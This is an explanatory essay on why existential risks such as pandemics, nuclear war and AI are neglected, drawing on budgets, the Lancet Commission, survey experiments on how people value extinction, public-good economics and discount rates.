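# Why existential risks are neglected, and how the outlooks behind the neglect might be changed

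## What does it mean to say that existential risks are neglected?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, because people would live on but lose most of what they might have achieved. The wider term "global catastrophic risk" covers any risk of serious harm on a world scale, including disasters from which humanity could recover. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed tens of millions of people, was a global catastrophe but did not threaten the species. A nuclear war might or might not be an existential catastrophe, depending on whether the survivors ever rebuilt.

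The philosopher Toby Ord did much to bring the idea to general readers. Ord (2020) argues in *Existential risk*, a chapter of *The Precipice*, that governments, academia and civil society all neglect existential risks. Many writers agree, and a good number blame an orientation, meaning a settled way of attending to and valuing things that a person, profession or society brings to many choices. They most often blame short-termism, which means giving near-term results more weight than some chosen benchmark justifies. The remedy they most often propose is longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism is the bolder claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions.

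Much of the argument relies on expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a health ministry can afford one of two programmes. One is certain to save 100 lives. The other has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million lives and otherwise saves nobody. Their expected values are 100 lives and 1,000 lives, so a minister who goes by expected value picks the second, even though it will very probably achieve nothing. Measures against extinction can be even more extreme gambles. With eight billion people alive, a measure that cut the chance of sudden extinction by one in a million would have an expected value of 8,000 lives, though it would almost certainly save none. Some philosophers reject deciding by expected value when probabilities are this small.

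### Three benchmarks

Neglecting a risk means doing less about it than a stated benchmark requires. Without a benchmark, calling a risk neglected means only that the speaker would like more done. Three benchmarks are common in this debate, and writers often switch between them.

One way to judge whether existential risks are neglected is to ask the public how much money should go to preventing a catastrophe and compare the answers with actual budgets. This method requires no ethical theory, but the answers vary with the wording of the question, and few respondents know what governments already spend.

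Another benchmark is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which finance ministries apply to roads and vaccines. It puts a money value on each life saved and compares the total with the cost. Defenders of this benchmark argue that it already calls for far more than governments spend. If a life saved is worth $10 million, the one-in-a-million measure discussed earlier is worth up to $80 billion to the world. A country of 80 million people that counts only its own citizens would expect to save 80 lives, worth $800 million. If the measure costs $1 billion, that country can refuse to pay for it without neglecting anything by its own accounts, even though the world would gain far more than the measure costs.

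An ethic that counts all future people gives much larger numbers. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, or about 10 million billion lives. The one-in-a-million measure then has an expected value of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now living, so almost any level of spending looks like neglect by this standard.

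The remedy also depends on the benchmark. If governments spend less than their citizens want, something is wrong with how budgets reflect public preferences, and we can recognize this without adopting a new ethic. If spending falls short only when we give unborn generations full weight, the public and its government may agree, and longtermists have to persuade both.

### What the money shows

The figure that writers quote most often is the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, the treaty has 189 member states but no international organisation to implement it. Instead, it has the support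 unit, which the member states fund and which a 2022 review conference enlarged from three staff to four. *The Precipice* put the convention's annual budget at $1.4 million, based on 2019 figures, and compared it with the $2.8 million a year it costs to run an average McDonald's restaurant.

A restaurant's costs have no bearing on how much safety another million dollars would buy, so the sister treaty on chemical weapons makes a fairer comparison. CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024), a report from treaty talks in Geneva, records that the United States delegation put the yearly cost of the chemical weapons organisation at about 82 million euros and proposed a body for biological weapons at around half that cost. At least one government, then, thought it reasonable to spend roughly thirty times the 2019 budget. Even this comparison is loose, because the chemical weapons inspectors had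 declared stockpiles to check and a biological body would have different work.

The unit's budget also excludes money that reaches the treaty by other routes. The European Union pays for regional workshops and a fellowship programme. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) in Africa* records a single $4.5 million agreement that runs from March 2026 to March 2029. None of these sums include national spending on biodefence and public health.

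A cheap treaty may still have worked. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the Geneva meetings for two decades, grants in CBW Events (2026) that the convention lacks institutions and formal verification. But he says biological weapons have not spread in the way many commentators feared, and gives the treaty a major part of the credit. A small budget is therefore not enough to show neglect. However, fifty years without a catastrophe would be quite likely even if the yearly risk were half a per cent, so the record does not show that the risk is negligible.

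*The Precipice* made a similar contrast for artificial intelligence (AI), with billions of dollars a year spent on making systems more capable and tens of millions on making them safe. Those figures date from 2020, and the ratio alone cannot show how much safety work would be enough.

In October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a panel convened by the medical journal *The Lancet*, made a much broader attempt to measure what the world leaves undone. It started from hundreds of possible threats and kept 17, including air pollution, smoking, climate change and pandemics, according to NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act*. It measured harm in disability-adjusted life years, each of which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen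 Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future* reports that the commission included a threat only if it could cause the loss of more than a billion such years by 2100 and if measures to reduce the loss existed.

The Commission judged that two of the 17, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, could cause extinction. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the journal's editorial, which called both unlikely. It also quotes the Commission's count of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, and its view that governments acting only for their own populations cannot solve such problems.

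The co-chair, Christopher Murray, stressed that humanity "still has the agency to act" on all 17 threats. This is partly a result of the method, which would have excluded any threat that nobody could do anything about. The estimates of avoidable loss are better evidence for his claim. For instance, holding global warming to about 1.8°C, rather than the 4.4°C of a bad scenario, would save about 1.89 billion years of healthy life.

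The Commission's figure for malicious AI shows how much a threat's ranking depends on the benchmark. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports a potential loss of about 10.4 billion healthy years by 2100, roughly the same as for obesity. The obesity estimate is based on a great deal of data, while the AI estimate is theoretical, and the forecasters the Commission consulted disagreed widely about it. Even if both numbers were exactly right, they would match only because the count stops in 2100. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, which obesity would not, so anyone who also counts the people of later centuries would rank the two threats very far apart.

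### How the lists of causes grew

Writers who accepted that the neglect was real then asked why it happens. Richard Posner, a United States federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, devoted a chapter of *Catastrophe* (2004) to the question. He grouped the causes as cultural, psychological and economic. The public and its leaders know little science and tend to defer to scientists, people handle very small probabilities badly, and politicians with short terms in office gain little from protecting foreigners or people not yet born.

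Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, narrowed the question to psychology in his chapter *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgement of Global Risks* (2008), which drew on decades of laboratory experiments. It covered the availability heuristic (judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind), scope neglect (valuing a problem with little regard to its size), overconfidence, and the tendency of bystanders to leave action to each other. Hardly any of those experiments concerned extinction, so they suggest only that these biases could affect how people judge it.

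Bostrom's 2013 paper added that safety from extinction is a global public good, which benefits every country, including those that did not help pay for it. Most of the people who would benefit are not yet born and so cannot pay. He also found that scholars had published far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction.

*The Precipice* sorts much of this into economic, political, psychological and historical reasons. The economic reason is the public good problem, across both countries and generations. The political reasons are that urgent matters crowd out distant ones and that it is hard to say whose responsibility such risks are. The psychological reasons are the availability heuristic and insensitivity to scale. The historical reason, which is the most distinctive, is that humanity acquired the power to destroy itself only in the middle of the twentieth century, and its much older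 moral traditions and political institutions may not have caught up yet. If that is right, some of the neglect should fade without any special effort.

Four diagnoses came out of these lists. The psychological one combined Yudkowsky's biases with the matching items in Posner and Ord. The economic one covered the public good problem and the short horizons of elected politicians. The national one began with the observation that each country waits for the others to pay, and added that a state that holds back from a dangerous technology may fear a rival that does not. The scientific one drew on Posner's remarks on deference to science and Bostrom's count of papers. *The Precipice* offers another example of the scientific problem. Climate researchers have published a great deal, but they have rarely studied warming of more than six degrees.

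### Values, beliefs and incentives

These diagnoses all infer a cause from inaction, which is difficult because the same inaction can have quite different causes. A government that spends nothing on a danger may place little value on the lives at stake. Its officials may care deeply but believe that the danger is remote or that nothing would help. Or they may care, believe the danger is real, and still hold back because acting would burden them and mostly benefit others.

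A little arithmetic makes the problem exact. Let *V* be the value that a decision-maker places on avoiding the catastrophe, *p* the cut in its probability that the decision-maker believes a programme would bring, *s* the share of the benefit that the decision-maker's position rewards, and *c* the programme's cost. The decision-maker acts if

*s* × *p* × *V* > *c*

If *V* is $100 billion, *p* is 1 in 10,000, *s* is 1 and *c* is $1 million, the left side comes to $10 million and the programme goes ahead. Reducing *V* to $5 billion, *p* to 1 in a million, or *s* to one twentieth would be enough on its own to bring the left side below $1 million and stop the programme. An observer who sees only the refusal can tell that the product was too small, but not which term made it so. The remedies for each term have little in common. Moral argument might raise *V* and better evidence might correct *p*,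 but neither does much for a well-meaning official whose trouble is *s*.

To separate values, beliefs and incentives as causes of neglect, a researcher has to vary one while holding the other two constant. An experimenter can test values most clearly by stating the probabilities and asking people to give up nothing; those who are still indifferent to the worst outcome probably do not value avoiding it. To test beliefs, a researcher can give people good evidence about the danger and see whether their choices change. To test incentives, a researcher can compare people who hold similar views in different positions, such as an official in office and the same official in retirement, or a town deciding on a flood wall that protects only itself and a country deciding on research that protects everyone. Archived minutes and letters also help, because they record what the people making the decisions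 thought the odds were.

A familiar thought experiment shows how easily such a test goes wrong. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, hardly anyone would oppose building a defence. The asteroid would change incentives as well as beliefs, because the danger would have a date, leaders now in office would be blamed for failing to act, and no industry would profit from the asteroid. Support for a defence therefore wouldn't show that people value survival enough and neglect other existential risks only because they believe those risks are low.

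The bioweapons treaty is a real example of the same puzzle. General indifference could explain why its office has only four people, but so could opposition from a few states. The working group that has been negotiating stronger arrangements since 2023 adopts its report by consensus, so a few unwilling states can keep the institution small however much the others would pay. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) describes talks in August 2026, when more than nine tenths of the text was agreed or nearly so and five working days remained. An Italian ambassador warned there that without agreement in December the whole process "risks imploding". This looks more like conflict among governments than general indifference, although repeated pleas for states to pay their dues on time suggest that the treaty is a low priority for some of them.

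Values, beliefs and incentives also shape one another. People who would support action may stay quiet because they wrongly think that few others agree, a shared mistake that psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. A company that earns money from a risky technology has an incentive to consider it safe, and its staff may sincerely come to believe that it is. A survey of those employees would record their belief but not the incentive that produced it. To detect the incentive's effect, a researcher would have to follow the same people after they leave the company and see whether they change their minds.

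## Do people fail to see how bad extinction would be?

The psychological diagnosis is that decision-makers underestimate a danger, which lowers *p*, or undervalue avoiding it, which lowers *V*. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible must also think that a safety programme can remove almost no risk, so their *p* is too small. Someone whose concern stops growing once a disaster passes a certain size will set *V* too low. Either mistake could produce neglect even if leaders had every incentive to act.

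### Why a danger without precedent might look small

The availability heuristic usually works, because common things are easy to recall, but it fails when the examples people remember are unrepresentative. As Yudkowsky recounts in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, people in a 1978 experiment guessed that accidents killed as many people as disease did, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that such mistakes closely matched the selective reporting of deaths in two newspapers.

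Research on flood plains offers a closer parallel to extinction. People there tended to assume that they needn't worry about floods larger than the worst they had recently lived through, and many refused insurance even when it was priced well below its fair value. Dams seem to have made matters worse. They stopped the small floods, which gave people a false sense of security, and the rare large floods then did so much damage that the yearly average rose. If experience limits what people worry about in this way, the limit is far below extinction, since the worst disasters in written history killed tens of millions of people, not billions.

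In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) built a more general theory on the same point. Societies can learn to manage dangers that recur, but nobody learns from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. He therefore expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public tends to worry more than experts about familiar hazards.

But the availability heuristic could also raise people's estimates of the risk. Someone who has watched a dozen films about the end of the world can easily picture it, and might overestimate the risk for that reason. The heuristic would lead to neglect only if films and novels influence people's estimates less than lived experience does.

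People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several dangers will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. Extinction could come from a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, AI or something nobody has thought of yet, so a person who dismisses each danger in turn as unlikely may badly underestimate the total risk.

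Optimism would lower *p* too. In one study that Yudkowsky describes, psychology students near the end of a year-long thesis predicted when they would hand it in, and when they would hand it in if everything went as badly as it could. They took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than they expected and a week longer than their worst case. In other experiments, people's realistic forecasts were practically the same as their best-case forecasts. A government that planned like this would leave catastrophe out of its forecasts. *Cognitive bias and how to improve sustainable decision making* (Korteling, Paradies and Sassen-van Meer, 2023) describes a similar tendency called normalcy bias, in which people underestimate both the likelihood of a disaster and its consequences because they expect things to keep working as normal.

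### Birds, lakes and billions of lives

The best-known evidence on *V* comes from a survey about birds. In 1991, researchers stopped about 1,200 shoppers in two malls in and near Atlanta and asked how much their households would pay each year, through higher prices, for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Different groups read that the nets would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. The usual explanation for this scope neglect is that people picture a single exhausted, oil-soaked bird and base their answer on how that image makes them feel.

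Scope neglect would be especially harmful for extinction risks, because measures against very unlikely disasters can compete for money only because so much is at stake. If people picture "a terrible war" and value preventing it about equally whether it would kill ten million people or everyone, the size of the worst case no longer makes up for its low probability, and the smaller, likelier disaster gets the money.

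Not everyone accepts that such results reveal a flaw in how people think. Carson (1997), an economist who ran surveys of this kind himself, conceded in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that surveys can produce them but argued that good design usually prevents them. He pointed out that respondents may misunderstand what is on offer, or doubt that anyone will deliver it. Critics had claimed that few tests put the question to separate groups, but he counted more than 30. He also checked the often-repeated claim that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to clean up all of Ontario's lakes than to clean up those in one small area. He read the figures off the original graph and found a difference of about 50 per cent, which nobody had tested for statistical significance. Oil companies also had reason to discredit a method that could put a high price on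 environmental damage, and the bird study appeared in a collection of research sponsored by Exxon.

Scope neglect also appears when human lives are at stake, though in a milder form. In one study, researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, but the amount people would pay to remove it rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Other work suggests that people's concern grows roughly logarithmically with the death toll, so that each extra zero adds about the same amount. On that scale, the death of all eight billion people would feel only about 40 per cent worse than the death of ten million, although 800 times as many people would die.

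The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this insensitivity to large numbers "psychic numbing", and thinks it can even make concern fall as the number of victims rises. In *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, Quist summarises Slovic's finding that sympathy can begin to fade when there are two victims instead of one. If concern does fall in this way, extinction would get less attention than a smaller disaster with identifiable victims.

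Yudkowsky suspected that some people think about extinction as if it belonged to myth or fiction. He had noticed that people who would never hurt a child sometimes say that humanity may not deserve to survive. He presented this only as an anecdotal observation and called for experiments on the psychology of existential risk. He also warned readers not to attribute a disagreement to bias before showing that the other person has the facts wrong.

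### How much worse is extinction than near-extinction?

The experiments he asked for came about a decade later. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied 2,507 people from the British and American public and among Oxford students. They began by asking 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad. About 78 per cent said it would, and the average rating of how strongly participants felt that it needs to be prevented was 6.0 on a seven-point scale.

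The main experiments adapted a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would think the difference between peace and the war with survivors was larger. He thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the death of everyone would also destroy humanity's whole future. Schubert and colleagues replaced peace with "no catastrophe", did not specify the cause of death, and lowered 99 per cent to 80 per cent so that recovery would seem more plausible.

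Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80 per cent of people dead, and everyone dead. Most ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Those participants then said whether the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead was worse than the step from 80 per cent dead to everyone dead, or the reverse. Choosing the step to extinction counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

The control group saw only the outcomes, and each of four other groups saw a variation. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the third, participants saw the original outcomes with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future. In the fourth, participants read that humanity, if it survived, would enjoy a very long future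 without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

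Parfit had guessed correctly about most people. All the variations raised the share above the control group's, though the rise for sterilisation in the American sample was too small to rule out chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. When the victims are zebras, or when nobody dies immediately, the suffering is less gripping and more people notice what the loss of a species means. Another possible explanation for the zebra result is that people are used to thinking of animals as species that need conserving and of humans as individuals.

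The control group's answers do not show that people are numb to large numbers. A respondent who counted deaths accurately would also say that the step from nobody to 80 per cent is worse, because it kills four times as many people as the step from 80 per cent to everyone. Parfit and the majority disagree about whether to count the people who would otherwise have lived later.

The reminder is the most useful variation for telling an oversight from a considered view, because it contained almost no new information. It shifted the British responses by about 27 percentage points and the American ones by 21. The people behind this shift seem simply not to have thought about the future, though a few may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. But half of the British respondents and three fifths of the Americans still gave the other answer after being reminded of the long-term consequences.

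The description of a wonderful future is a different kind of test, because it gave people new information. In the opening survey, people expected that if humanity survived, its future would be only about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction worse. People who were more optimistic in general also thought extinction worse, so an optimist may underrate the danger and yet care more about avoiding it.

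The table's percentages exclude participants who ranked the outcomes in some other order. These participants made up 17 per cent of the British control group and about a third of the Oxford students' control group, so the share of all participants who found extinction uniquely bad was lower than the table suggests.

The final column of the table covers only 71 people, whom Schubert and colleagues recruited through online groups about existential risk and a newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Their answers might mean that finding extinction uniquely bad leads people to work against it, or equally that people who join such groups hear Parfit's argument there. People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but Schubert and colleagues consider this only suggestive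 evidence that reflection favours Parfit's view.

### Bad, likely and sixth on the list

People could still neglect an unusually bad outcome if they thought it impossible or unavoidable. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, run between July 2022 and March 2024, that examined whether people see extinction this way.

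In the three surveys, 66 to 70 per cent of participants said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, so the detached attitude Yudkowsky described exists but is not typical. In the sample asked about prevention, 92 per cent thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

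The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent, although the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk, the median estimate was 6 per cent. These figures suggest that the public thinks extinction about as likely as the experts do, which is not what Wiener's theory predicts.

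Coleman and colleagues then asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority of governments and society. The median answers were 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. Among the Americans, 71 per cent gave a likelihood higher than their own estimate of the risk, as did 64 per cent of the Chinese.

A separate American sample ranked eight issues by how much society should prioritise them. Preventing extinction came sixth, with an average rank of 5.3, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Opinions varied more about extinction than about any other issue.

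Simple arithmetic makes that order look less perverse. A 5 per cent chance of extinction over a century amounts to an expected 170,000 American deaths a year. That is several times the number who die on the roads, but far below the roughly three million who die each year from all causes, mostly disease. Someone who cared only about Americans now alive could rank health care above extinction, and extinction above car crashes, without getting the numbers wrong.

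Participants thought the world should spend much more on preventing extinction than they believed it was spending. The median estimate of current spending was 2 per cent of global income, and the median view of the right amount was 11 per cent. That is roughly the share the world spends on health care, and participants did not have to say what they would cut to pay for it, so it is hardly a budget proposal. Even 2 per cent is more than $2 trillion a year. People who believe that governments already spend that much may feel little urgency because they overestimate the spending, not because they fail to see how bad extinction would be.

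### Two attempts to change priorities

If people set priorities by comparing a risk's probability with some threshold, lowering the threshold should raise the risk's priority. Coleman and colleagues tested this on 1,000 Americans. Half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's highest priority. Everyone then answered the same question about a risk to all of humanity. The researchers expected that thinking about the city first would make it clear how much more is at stake in extinction.

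The question about the city lowered the median required likelihood from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Participants then chose between preventing extinction and five ordinary social issues on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the social issue) to +3 (strongly favouring preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 without the question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

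Coleman and colleagues take this as evidence that people do not base their priorities mainly on the likelihoods they state, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The share of people whose threshold exceeded their own estimate of the risk fell from 75 to 63 per cent, so the question changed this for only about one person in eight. If those people alone had raised their priorities by one point each, the average would have risen by about 0.12. That is close to the rise of 0.10 that the researchers saw, and too small for them to distinguish from zero. Some participants may also have lowered their second number merely to keep it consistent with their first.

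In the other experiment, a group of Americans took a 10-to-15-minute course in reasoning with expected value. In one example, precautions against a volcanic eruption were worth their cost because the eruption, though unlikely, could kill thousands. Most of the group learned the method, with 85 per cent getting at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to apply the method to extinction.

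The trained group's priorities were almost identical to those of an untrained group, at −0.69 against −0.68 on the same scale, and their required likelihood barely changed. But their median estimate of the risk fell from 12 per cent to 5 per cent. As a result, more trained than untrained people thought extinction was too unlikely to come first, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps the practice problems led people to take more care over probabilities, or just made them think of small ones.

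Coleman and colleagues suggest several reasons why the training did not change participants' priorities. Participants may not have known how to apply the method they learned for volcanoes to extinction. They may already have been roughly weighing chances against stakes, in which case the training taught them nothing new. Or their priorities may be more or less fixed, whatever the calculation shows. The results are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The difference matters because people who already reason by expected value do not need correcting, while those with fixed priorities would not change them in response.

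The surveys also left gaps in what they measured. People who agree that humanity could reduce the risk may still doubt that anyone knows how, or expect only a tiny reduction for a great deal of money. Others may think that extinction will come eventually, whatever anybody does. Because *p* is the reduction in risk, not the risk itself, a person could put the risk at 15 per cent and still sensibly prefer to spend money on hospitals if they thought little could be done to lower it.

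### Do the answers mean what they seem to?

Most of these participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Coleman and colleagues recruited the Chinese sample through another online service and excluded 59 of its 202 members for failing an attention check, which left 143. Neither sample reliably represents its country's population.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or a severe loss of human control was 50 per cent before the talk and 70 per cent after it. This shows that such estimates can change considerably in an evening. But the figures are weak evidence of what the public thinks, because these people had chosen to attend and the question covered more than extinction.

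The wording of the question can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. In a follow-up survey, it first gave people examples of known odds, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million. Readers who discussed the result under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suspected anchoring, in which people stay close to whatever numbers they have just seen. People tend to answer between 1 and 99 when asked for a percentage, and to give very small numbers after seeing examples of very rare events.

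The two answers differ by a factor of 750,000, and they support opposite accounts of the neglect. If people really believe that the chance is 5 per cent, disbelief cannot be holding them back, but if they believe it is 1 in 15 million, disbelief would be enough to explain the neglect and Wiener's theory would look right. Probably many people have no settled number and make one up when surveyed. In an older survey, only 3 per cent of people expected extinction within a hundred years, which suggests that most people do not feel that the danger is close, whatever percentage they write down.

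Judgements of priority are unstable too. In one of the surveys, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, yet 71 per cent gave numbers that implied it should not. At least a third of them must have done both. Agreeing with a worthy statement is easy, but a ranking forces people to put something else lower. Average answers on the scale from −3 to +3 also differed, falling above zero among people who weren't asked the city question and below zero among people who weren't given the training, though the researchers had recruited both groups from the same website within three months.

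Clear majorities in several samples, under various wordings, call extinction bad and think that society can do something about it. Ignorance of how bad extinction would be therefore cannot explain the neglect by itself. The evidence that people also think extinction is likely is weaker, because it depends heavily on asking for answers as percentages.

### Error or preference

Calling someone biased implies that they would change their mind if they saw the matter clearly. Many people who rank poverty and health care above extinction might not change theirs. They may believe, as a number of philosophers do, that people suffering now have a stronger claim on help than people who might never exist. Respondents in the 2019 survey gave answers close to the middle of the scale when asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Anyone unsure about that has little reason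 to count trillions of possible lives in *V*. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not properly measure how much weight people give to those already alive, and that this weight could explain part of the ranking.

Most economists would be reluctant to call such a ranking a mistake. Carson says that economists generally respect what people want without questioning their motives, as long as people understand what they are choosing. Evidence that they don't understand would count against the ranking. The Parfit experiment provides some, because the reminder changed many answers without telling people much they didn't already know. Those who kept their answers after reading it plausibly meant them, and changing their minds would take an ethical argument. Psychologists have tried such arguments, and have also tried correcting people who underestimate how much others care about future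 generations.

A preference for present needs also fits poorly with the spending figures. The public puts health care and education first, but people drawn from it still said that the world should devote 11 per cent of its income to preventing extinction, more than five times what they thought governments and others were spending.

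## Why do economic incentives leave existential risks underfunded?

Many people say they would spend more on protection from extinction than they believe the world now spends. Economists who study why funding falls short look mainly at *s*, the share of a programme's benefit that a decision-maker is rewarded for, given their position.

### Who pays for a benefit that everyone receives?

Asteroid defence shows why Bostrom called safety from extinction a global public good. A country that builds a system for deflecting large asteroids cannot avoid protecting its neighbours too, and its own citizens are no less safe for it. The neighbours therefore have little reason to contribute.

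Suppose a programme costs 10 and is worth 500 to a world of 100 equal countries, so each country would gain 5. The total benefit is fifty times the cost, but any country that paid for the programme alone would lose 5, so none does. If all 100 agreed to contribute 0.1 each, every country would have a net gain of 4.9. But each would gain slightly more by letting the other 99 pay, so the agreement may fail unless someone can enforce it.

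This example depends on every country being small. A country that receives a quarter of the benefit gains 125, so it should pay the full 10 even if nobody else contributes. In general, a country gains by acting alone when its share of the benefit is worth more than the whole cost, which here means a share above 2 per cent. Gottlieb (2022), a philosopher writing about space colonies in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation*, points out that the United States has only about 4.5 per cent of the world's people and would receive only that share of the benefit. But 4.5 per cent of 500 is 22.5, more than twice what the programme costs.

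Large countries may still leave the work undone. If two of them each receive a quarter of the benefit, each would rather pay than go without, but would prefer the other to pay, so both may wait. A large country also has no selfish reason to fund programmes with a lower return. If a programme cost 10 and was worth 30 to the world, a country receiving a quarter of the benefit would gain only 7.5. Because of this public good problem, we should expect large countries to skip many worthwhile measures, but not necessarily the best ones.

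Self-interest alone could justify substantial spending on existential risks. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, discussed this in a May lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), drawing on the economist Charles Jones. Jones starts from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. If they will pay $10,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, economists value a life saved at $10 million. Jones's baseline calculation for the risk from AI gives no weight to future generations and still justifies spending more than 8 per cent of GDP a year to reduce that risk. Some of his other versions justify 1 per cent.

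If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction would be worth about $3.4 trillion to the 340 million people of the United States alone. Such estimates depend on guesses about *p*, how much risk money can remove. But if they are roughly right, the largest countries are failing to fund risk reduction that would pay for itself through domestic benefits, so free-riding cannot be the main reason for the underfunding.

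### Leaving it to the next generation

Even if every country paid its share, each generation would be tempted to leave the cost to the next. Gottlieb calls this intergenerational buck-passing. Countries that free-ride on one another can bargain, make threats or sign treaties, but future people can't do any of this with the present generation. They can then pass the problem on in turn, because the people after them can't bargain with them either.

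Passing the buck to later generations is safe only if the disaster won't happen soon. Gottlieb's example is a self-sufficient colony of a million people on Mars, which he wants as a refuge in case of disaster on Earth. He cites an estimate that it would take at least a century before such a colony could feed itself, so a generation that leaves the work to its grandchildren gives up little. But ignoring an engineered pandemic that might come within ten years puts the present generation's own lives at risk, so buck-passing explains much less about why such risks are neglected.

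Gottlieb also argues that the United States paid for the Apollo programme mainly to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, so it may not show that democracies will pay for other grand projects in space. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at 4.4 per cent in 1966 and had fallen to 0.5 per cent by 2018. In a 1972 survey, more than 60 per cent of respondents thought the country was spending too much on space exploration. Apollo is only indirect evidence because it offered no protection from catastrophe, but it fits the idea that governments pay when they expect a reward soon.

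### What is a distant benefit worth today?

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which future benefits are marked down relative to present ones. At a rate *r*, a benefit *F* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *F* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. A government that could prevent $1 trillion of damage 200 years from now should therefore spend up to $137 billion on it today at a discount rate of 1 per cent, but only $58 million at 5 per cent.

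Economists usually build the rate from a formula by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher:

*r* = *δ* + *η* × *g*

Here *g* is the yearly growth of consumption, *η* measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, and *δ* is pure time preference, the preference for having a benefit sooner just because it is sooner. If *η* is 1 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, a planner with no pure time preference discounts at 2 per cent, and one whose *δ* is 3 per cent discounts at 5 per cent.

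The growth term makes sense for money, since an extra dollar will matter less to our descendants if they are richer than we are. But that is no reason to think their lives are worth less, and if humanity dies out, there will be no rich descendants. Leigh accepts discount rates of 3 to 5 per cent for comparing income in different years, but thinks they are poorly suited to valuing the survival of future generations.

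The choice of discount rate greatly affects policy. Gottlieb cites an estimate that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $51 of damage at a 3 per cent rate and $125 at 2 per cent. He also notes that Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus, in their economic studies of climate change, made very different recommendations because they used different discount rates, not because they disagreed about the climate.

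Philosophers and economists disagree most about *δ*, the rate of pure time preference. Venkatesh (2025), in *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, quotes a calculation by the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit that at 1 per cent a year, one life today outweighs a million lives about 1,400 years from now. At 10 per cent, it outweighs a million lives 145 years from now. In Leigh's example, a rate of 5 per cent would make Christopher Columbus worth more than all eight billion people now alive. Critics of pure time preference conclude that the date of a life cannot matter morally.

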